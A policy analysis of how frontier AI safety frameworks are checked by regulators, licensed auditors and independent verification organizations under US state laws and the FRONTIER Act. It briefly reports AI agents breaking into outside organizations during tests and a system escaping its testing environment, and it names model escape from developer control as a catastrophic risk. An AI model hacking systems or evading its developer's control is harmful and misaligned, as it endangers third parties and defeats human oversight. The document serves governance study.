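# Delegating routine oversight of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks to lead regulators and auditors

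## Safety frameworks and the three parties to a delegation

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. American laws identify these companies by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, and then use revenue or spending to identify the largest. The developers write their own rules for handling the worst risks from their models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model that escapes human control. These rules are usually called a safety framework, though several statutes use the term "frontier AI framework".

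Since 2025 a few legislatures have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The authority legally responsible for checking compliance can use its own staff or delegate the routine checks. It may delegate them to a lead regulator, which is another public authority assigned to supervise a particular developer, or to a licensed auditor, which is a private body the state has approved for the work. In a proper delegation, the authority keeps the power to punish the developer, take over the checks and dismiss the delegate. Banking, aviation and shipping have relied on such arrangements for decades, but in frontier AI they exist mostly in bills.

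### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer will have specified protections in place before going further. A framework therefore needs risk thresholds, which describe the dangerous capabilities in advance, and capability tests, which show whether a model has reached them. It also needs matching safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, monitoring of users, or limits on access. It covers the security of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model without the developer's safeguards. A section on internal governance states who reviews the test results, who decides on a release and who can object.

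The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, shows how the parts of a safety framework fit together. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open new routes, and OpenAI wants safeguards during its development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process.

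An outsider with access to the records could fairly easily check whether OpenAI ran the tests and whether the advisory group met. It is much harder to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and under the framework the company makes that judgment itself. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its framework prescribes, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework would reduce the risk enough. A delegate may receive either task or both.

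The statutes require safety frameworks to cover much the same topics. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, lists thresholds for catastrophic risk, measures against that risk, cybersecurity for model weights, internal governance, and decisions about deployment and internal use. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, which may begin long before any release.

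"Catastrophic risk" has a legal definition, and a narrow one. In the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives three ways in which this could come about:

- the model provides help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
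- the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would constitute murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutory definition of risk excludes biased decisions, small frauds and lost jobs. Its threshold of 50 casualties is still far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's own definition, so a developer could follow its framework fully and leave part of the statutory risk unaddressed.

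### From promise to legal duty

Safety frameworks began as promises by AI companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies told governments that they would publish one. A company that broke its framework risked little more than embarrassment, and it could rewrite the framework at any time. In its 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

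Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law and can face a civil penalty. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes nearly the same duty from January 1, 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo audits by an independent third party.

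According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California, New York and Illinois all require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. The states differ on smaller points. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their ownership filings up to date.

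All of these laws let developers write their own frameworks. A company can still delete a commitment it finds inconvenient, so long as it publishes the change in time. A detailed, cautious framework also gives the state more to enforce than a vague one, so companies have an incentive to be vague. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days. These would leave less room for vagueness, though somebody would still have to judge whether a given framework meets them.

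Events in 2026 made the checking urgent. In July, OpenAI found that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had likely broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations. Representative Erin Houchin introduced the FRONTIER Act with colleagues on July 23. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), she pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such incidents should not be kept from the public. The public cannot see this testing, and an outsider cannot tell from a published framework whether the company followed it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The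 New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the poll combined the two in one question, so it is unclear how much of this concern was about safety.

### What passes between the parties

A delegation has three parties: the delegating authority (national or international), the delegate, and the developer. The authority gives the delegate a mandate that sets which developers to examine, what standard to apply, and the terms on which the delegate keeps the job. The developer gives the delegate access to documents, staff, test results and sometimes the models themselves. The delegate sends reports to the authority, and the public usually sees a less detailed version. The authority sanctions the developer for a breach and the delegate for bad work. Payment complicates this arrangement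 because a private auditor commonly gets its fee from the company it examines.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set up such a structure with private delegates called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the Under Secretary would license and oversee. A "very large" developer would have to retain an IVO and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A developer falls in that tier if, together with its affiliates, it had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Only the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, and would have to justify the order at a hearing and in court. The bill makes this procedure the only way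 for any federal actor to restrict a model on that ground.

Delegating to a lead regulator transfers the same things as delegating to an auditor, but on different terms. A public authority has its own statute and budget and often its own power to fine, so the delegating authority may end up sharing the power to impose sanctions. The mandate comes from a law or an agreement between governments, so ending it is a political act, and a weightier one than revoking an auditor's license. However, a developer can't choose its lead regulator as easily as its auditor, although it can sometimes choose where to put its headquarters. The EU AI Act mostly avoids delegation for frontier developers because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities.

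One way to tell whether an arrangement is a delegation is to ask whether the checker's finding of a serious breach would reach an official with the power to act on it, even if the developer disputed the finding. In several arrangements that look similar from outside, the finding may never leave the company.

### Audits and accords that fall short

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the broad term "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outside parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. The Center says outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that a company lacks, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure are notoriously hard to build. Delegation is a much narrower category, because much third-party assessment involves no public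 authority.

In the simplest case, a developer buys an audit for itself. It chooses the auditor, sets the scope, receives the report and decides what to publish. An honest outside auditor may well catch problems that the staff missed, but the auditor works for the developer, and no official has to read the report.

SB 315 falls somewhere in between. Illinois requires developers to be audited, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the act does not create a system for licensing and overseeing auditors like the one in the federal draft. The state therefore does not vouch for the auditors and has no license to revoke if one does poor work. Whether this counts as delegation depends partly on how the word is defined, but it clearly lacks an authority's power to dismiss its delegate.

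Industry self-regulation also resembles delegation. Companies agree on standards and police one another, usually through a body they fund. Such a body can become a true delegate if a statute puts a regulator above it. For example, FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers, works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without such a regulator, the members can weaken the standards together, and none of them has much reason to expose a rival because it may be exposed next.

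The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the easiest of these to mistake for delegation, because it has both a president's signature and an external auditor. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new preferred term for AI.) Donald Trump signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length, and the commitments come in four layers:

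1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
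4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditors and sees to the repairs.

The auditor's report therefore goes to the board, and the Accord does not provide for sending it to an agency. The Accord also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*), and the description is accurate. A signatory that dropped its auditor next year would break a promise to the president and might suffer politically, but no court could enforce the Accord against it.

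The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A law that copied the four layers would make the audit compulsory. To count as delegation, it would also have to give some authority a say in who the auditor is and a right to see what the auditor finds.

### The laws and bills, and Congress after the November elections

Seven instruments recur in the debate. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

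| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Sponsors or makers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | Sen. Scott Wiener, 2025 | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Sen. Andrew Gounardes, 2025 | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Illinois General Assembly, 2026 | Passed; press coverage treated it as law by September 2026 |
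| SB 813 | California | Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2025 | Bill of the 2025–2026 session |
| AB 1405 | California | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025 | Bill of the 2025–2026 session |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, July 23, 2026 | Bill in the House, under revision |
| EU AI Act | European Union | European Parliament and Council, 2024 | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |

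The entry for Illinois is uncertain. SB 315 was still awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with the federal draft. By mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, which suggests that the governor had signed the bill in between. The two California bills are useful mainly as examples of detailed drafting. SB 813 would have the state designate IVOs, and AB 1405 would set up a state enrollment system for AI auditors. Virginia considered a licensing scheme for IVOs, but the bill it enacted in 2026 only orders a study of such a scheme.

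The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by Saxena's count none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

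Democrats then won control of both chambers in the elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build their own successors with little human involvement) and submit that work to audit.

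Congress has enacted none of this. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects after that are uncertain. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing. But a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who prefers self-policing, and the bill will compete with others. One is Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would put a federal standards agency in charge of the process for testing models, according to Crowell & Moring.

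As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision instead sets a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). This change has the largest consequences for delegation, because a developer could then have a federally licensed IVO, an Illinois auditor and any others that states require, each reporting to a different authority on the same framework.

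## Which judgements are delegated and which the state keeps

Checking a safety framework involves facts, technical judgment and values. Whether a company ran a test before releasing a model is a matter of fact. Whether the test would have caught a dangerous model takes technical judgment. How much danger the public should accept in exchange for a useful product is a question of values, and in a democracy people expect somebody accountable to voters to answer it. A compliance audit deals mostly with the facts, while an adequacy assessment takes technical judgment and, unless the state has already set an acceptable level of risk, a value judgment.

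### One clause under both reviews

Suppose that a developer's safety framework contains this invented clause:

> Before releasing a model to customers, we run our biological weapons test on it. If the model scores above 60%, we release it only behind a filter that blocks at least 95% of the dangerous requests in our test collection. The head of safety signs off on both results.

In March the developer released a model that had scored 71%. The filter blocked 97% of the requests, and the head of safety signed the form a week before the release.

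A compliance auditor would ask for the dated test logs, the filter results and the signed form, and might interview the engineers who ran the tests. The auditor would also want proof that customers got the same versions of the model and filter that the developer had tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that modest changes after a test, such as a looser filter threshold or a new tool, can make a system much easier to misuse. The developer passes if the records all match.

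An adequacy assessor would first ask why the clause uses 60%. If the test is multiple-choice, a model could score badly and still be good at explaining why an experiment failed, which may be the help an attacker needs most. The assessor would ask for evidence that the score tracks real danger, and would probably have outside biologists try to get more out of the model than the company's own testers did. The assessor would also ask who wrote the collection of dangerous requests. If the engineers who built the filter wrote them, the 97% is weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who words requests differently.

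Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it may not be enough, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that watches its users might close the account long before the hundredth. The assessor would therefore want to see how the company monitors accounts, which the clause doesn't mention. The clause also applies only to releases to customers, so employees could use the unfiltered model for months before release.

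This developer could keep all its promises and pass the audit but still fail the assessment. It would also have failed the audit if the head of safety had forgotten to sign, even though its safeguards would have been no weaker. A regulator who received only compliance reports would penalise the company for the missing signature and would not learn about the filter.

### What a compliance review involves

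Judging compliance is easier to delegate than judging adequacy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) already gives a fairly detailed proposal for how to check compliance. It is written mainly for companies that commission a review voluntarily, and it sets adequacy aside. At the time, twelve companies had published a safety framework, and two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to having an outsider review their compliance.

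The reviewer first has to decide how to make a framework checkable. The quickest way is to use the text as it stands, which leaves the reviewer to interpret any ambiguous wording. A second way is to translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. The invented clause would yield about five controls: the company ran the test before release, recorded the score, tested the filter, obtained the signature, and gave customers the configuration it had tested. A third way is to treat the framework as a set of processes and rate how mature each one is.

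Homewood and colleagues then set out three levels of ambition. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reviews the company's stated governance, using sources such as public documents and organization charts. The review has no fixed interval, the company announces only that it took place, and the findings don't delay development or deployment. The middle version adds a specialist evaluation firm such as METR or Apollo Research, internal reports, staff interviews and a light list of controls, and it takes place every 12 months. In the comprehensive version, the accountants work with domain experts and also examine monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas. The term "third-party compliance review" therefore means little by itself, because a company could truthfully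 claim one at the minimalist level even if the reviewer had done no interviews or tests.

The evidence that reviews help comes from outside AI. Homewood and colleagues cite findings that employees worked better when they expected an audit, and that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. They also suggest that proof that rivals keep to their frameworks could ease the pressure to rush across the industry, since OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released.

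The drawbacks of third-party review are its cost, which weighs most on small companies, and the security risk. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, dividing sensitive material among several reviewers and keeping some documents in a reading room. The risk would be greater with an adequacy assessor, who needs deeper access to the models.

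### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, applies the two reviews to companies of different sizes. Section 4(c) covers "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with its own framework. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor would need to have shown competence, including experience with experts in frontier safety, but would not need a license.

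Section 5 applies only to "very large" developers, defined by thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Their IVO would continually assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and would report at least every six months. Its work would also cover models that the company uses only internally, so the IVO would encounter the gap in the invented clause. The duties are cumulative, so these developers would undergo both the compliance audit and the adequacy assessment.

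Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and compares the two reviews to grading an essay. A glance shows whether the student answered the question, while judging whether the argument is sound takes real work. This difference in effort explains why the bill reserves the harder review for a few companies. The comparison slightly understates the work in the easier review, since confirming that a company released exactly what it tested can take much more than a glance.

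Company size is also a rough proxy for danger. King points out that a developer counts as very large only if it meets both conditions, so a research venture with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt from section 5. The lower tier also requires revenue, so the venture would be exempt from section 4(c) too and would not have to publish a framework. King would let either condition suffice. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with less computation, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

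The judgments would end up in these hands:

| Judgment | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Which harms count as catastrophic | Congress, in the Act's definitions |
| Which developers fall under the Act | Congress; the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds |
| What every framework must address | Congress, with minimum requirements from the Under Secretary |
| What a developer commits itself to do | The developer |
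| Whether it kept those commitments | The compliance auditor, and also the IVO for very large developers |
| Whether framework and safeguards are adequate | The IVO, with methods that the Under Secretary approved when licensing it |
| Whether an IVO's findings need a second look | The Under Secretary, who may order an extra assessment at any time |
| Whether to suspend or restrict a model | The Secretary of Commerce |
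| Whether to seek a penalty | The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in |

Most of this is an ordinary division of labor between a public authority and its inspectors. The row on adequacy is unusual because of the standard the IVO would apply.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. On the simplest reading, the IVO compares two expected values:

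probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model will almost certainly bring $50 billion in benefits but could, if misused, kill 100,000 people. An assessor who values each life at $10 million would put that catastrophe at $1 trillion, so the model passes if the chance of it is below 5%. It passes at 1%, even though the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and fails at 10%. The verdict therefore depends on telling a 1% chance from a 10% chance, which nobody can yet do reliably. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a field with no settled science of assessment, in which nobody reports the uncertainty in test results.

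Even with better measurement, the assessor would still have to make value judgements. These include whether the developer's profits count as a benefit, whether to compare the model with having no such model or with the slightly weaker one already on the market, and whether a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves more weight than its expected harm suggests. An assessor could defend more than one answer to each. The formula also permits more danger in a more useful model, and it requires no further safeguards once the benefits outweigh the risks, even if those safeguards would cost little.

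Some weighing of benefits against risks is unavoidable, since a demand for zero risk would amount to a ban. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this when it approves a drug. But the FDA is a public agency, while under the FRONTIER Act a private organization would do the weighing for a client that wants to sell the product.

The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for assessments and approve each IVO's methods, and so would determine how much public judgement passes to the IVOs. The Under Secretary could use those powers to specify which benefits count and what probability of a given catastrophe is acceptable, but the bill's list of required regulations doesn't call for either. Without such rules, each IVO would answer these questions in its own methodology, and two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model from the same test results. It would be better for a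 public authority to publish a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe and leave the IVO to estimate whether a developer stays below it. The estimates would still be unreliable, but a private firm would no longer decide how many expected deaths a product's benefits can justify.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the theory behind the bill's division between public goals and private methods, developing an idea that the two first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the bill would regulate. They begin by arguing that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough for AI, and that when governments respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, choices about values go to people voters cannot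 remove.

Hadfield and Clark propose a market in regulation. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers or as principles, and licenses and audits private regulators. Companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete on their methods. For instance, a bank regulator might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems, whereas a traditional agency would write rules and send inspectors. Hadfield and Clark think that such tools are essential and that the public sector is unlikely to build them. They also expect private regulators to work across borders with a license from each government, and governments that agree to do so would recognize one another's tests.

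The FRONTIER Act follows this design only in part. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could write requirements and penalize violations, while an IVO would mostly assess, recommend and report. The larger difference is that in their theory the government makes the value judgment when it sets the goal, whereas the bill's formula delegates much of that judgment.

The theory also works best where the government can count results. Hadfield and Clark's examples include fraudulent transactions and accidents involving self-driving cars, which happen often enough for the government to tell within a year or two which private regulator does better. Catastrophes are rare, and the aim is to have none, so a clean record hardly distinguishes a lax IVO from a strict one. If a lax IVO approved five models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the probability that it would still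 have a clean record after three years is 0.99^15, or 86%. For a strict IVO whose models carried a tenth of that risk, the probability is 98.5%.

Commerce would have to judge IVOs by their methods, but the market was created because government is short of the expertise this requires. Near misses could help, since Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation that they are often early warnings of later failures. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. Repeated incidents among one IVO's clients would give Commerce at least some measurable evidence about that IVO.

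### Competition on leniency

If Commerce can't easily see how rigorous an IVO is, an IVO may profit from being lenient with its clients. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* bases its case against IVOs on this conflict of interest. Developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, and a strict assessor could lose clients to a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues, who favor private auditors, cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. IVOs would start in that position because only a handful of companies would need one.

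King replies that IVOs would have reputations to protect and licenses to lose. He thinks no developer wants an assessor that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than the others. But a lenient assessor does less work, so it can be faster and cheaper than a rigorous one, and this part of his reply rather supports the fear. Brundage and colleagues suggest a better reason for developers to want rigor. Insurers, investors and government buyers could use audits to tell careful developers from careless ones, and would presumably discount a report from an assessor known to be lenient. That would matter most to companies still trying to win such customers.

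The threat of losing a license is the stronger part of King's answer, but it depends on Commerce noticing bad work and being willing to act. Commerce may become reluctant to revoke a license if there are only three or four IVOs and revoking one leaves a developer without an assessor. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter article that is suspicious of regulation, adds that if few organizations qualify, the wait for an assessment can itself keep a small competitor out of the market. The article also proposes periodic tests of the assessors' performance, which would give Commerce evidence of leniency before anything went wrong.

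AI Frontiers would replace the IVOs with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, whereas an IVO might not. But insurers need data to set a price, and Brundage and colleagues report that some already exclude harm from AI because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. A disaster could also cost more than an insurer can pay, and the insurer has no more reason than an IVO to be careful about losses beyond that point.

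Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework calls for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). The concern is well founded wherever the developer picks and pays the assessor and the state cannot check the work. More competition among assessors would not fix this and might make it worse.

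### Private delegates or public supervisors

Public officials could do the assessments themselves, and some evidence suggests they would do them well. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, have found safety problems in models, and the developers fixed those problems before release. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that governments should not do most of the auditing. Frontier systems change quickly, and auditors need specialized knowledge and sustained access to confidential material. They say most governments have trouble recruiting and keeping enough experts, and adapting quickly to new kinds of models.

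Pay makes recruiting harder. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by salaries that universities can't match. Governments can rarely match them either. A private auditor has more freedom to set salaries, but it would compete with the developers for the same people and pass the cost on to those developers.

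Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. Governments already regulate, enforce the law and run national security policy, and using private auditors with different incentives would divide the work among more institutions. The authorities would still set minimum standards for the auditors, supervise them and punish negligent ones. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work at METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to get such work. The argument about power is still serious, and events in the summer of 2026 gave it some support.

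In June, Donald Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a system under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the group worked for the next eight weeks without published criteria. During that time, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. By early August, the White House was saying it would keep the system secret. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle, but she objects to the government's discretion and wants published thresholds and fixed time limits.

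Those remedies would work for a public supervisor as well as a private one. IVOs would not remove politics from oversight either, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses them. The events of the summer do support writing down the standard and the procedure, whoever carries out the assessment.

The case for public supervision rests on information and accountability. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that some agencies hold classified information that may bear on whether a model is safe to release. A private assessor might judge a safeguard sufficient without knowing that a hostile state had already found a way around it. A public supervisor also doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and a legislature can call the supervisor's head to explain a decision. Third Way counts both CAISI and IVOs among the strongest options for mandatory vetting.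 Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and, according to Amuse on X, considers third-party audits alone insufficient.

CAISI could not take on that role immediately. King points out that it has no legal authority to regulate, and Hatheway notes that it works through voluntary agreements with developers. King proposes that it supply testing methods for others to use, and notes that the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029. That money would also help with delegation, because officials who can run the tests themselves are much harder for an IVO to fool.

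Either arrangement is open to capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the Center also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford and new rivals can't. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have floated similar ideas. The companies that would hire the IVOs are thus helping to shape the rules for them, though their support doesn't show that the bill is weak. Public agencies are vulnerable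 too. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to excessive self-certification and deference, in an industry with a full-time public regulator.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI Governance Lab, adds that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act as introduced is open to this objection. Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that refuses access, fails to answer an IVO's report or misleads the government about its response. It sets no fine for safeguards the IVO finds inadequate. Unless the danger became imminent, a developer could receive the same adverse finding every six months, reply on time that it planned no changes, and owe no fine under that section.

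## Licensing, choosing and paying auditors

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and both let the client choose which one. A developer could therefore still look for a lenient auditor, though only among those on the register.

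### California's compulsory register

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without first registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An applicant files its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

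Registration is more like a business listing than a license, because the law sets no examination or minimum experience for it. The Agency must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law demands more of auditors once they are registered. An auditor's team must have the skills for the particular audit, and the auditor must follow widely recognized standards where these exist. Its report must describe anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess and any gaps in its access. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years.

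The law also restricts the auditor's ties to its client. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, and it may not audit a system it helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone who, in the preceding 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff may not discuss employment with the client while they are auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill also barred an auditor from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version has no such waiting period, so an auditor could start negotiating a job with the developer within days of signing a favorable report.

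A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its own profession's standards automatically satisfies AB 1405's rules on independence and the contents of reports. This means large accounting firms don't have to follow a second set of rules on these matters, but their profession didn't write its standards with tests of AI models' biological weapons capabilities in mind.

The register also covers less than its name suggests. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, so an audit of whether it does should count. But SB 53 does not require the framework to be adequate. An assessor who judged only the framework's adequacy, or who tested a model for dangerous capabilities, could probably work in California without registering.

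### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 is meant for assessors who can judge risk. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in choosing methods for doing so. An applicant must show its qualifications and disclose the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it would use, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Agency writes the criteria for designation. At a minimum it must consider whether the applicant:

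- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its choice of methods;
- has enough technical experts, on its staff or under contract;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- is free of operational dependence on the companies it assesses, and of their control over its conclusions.

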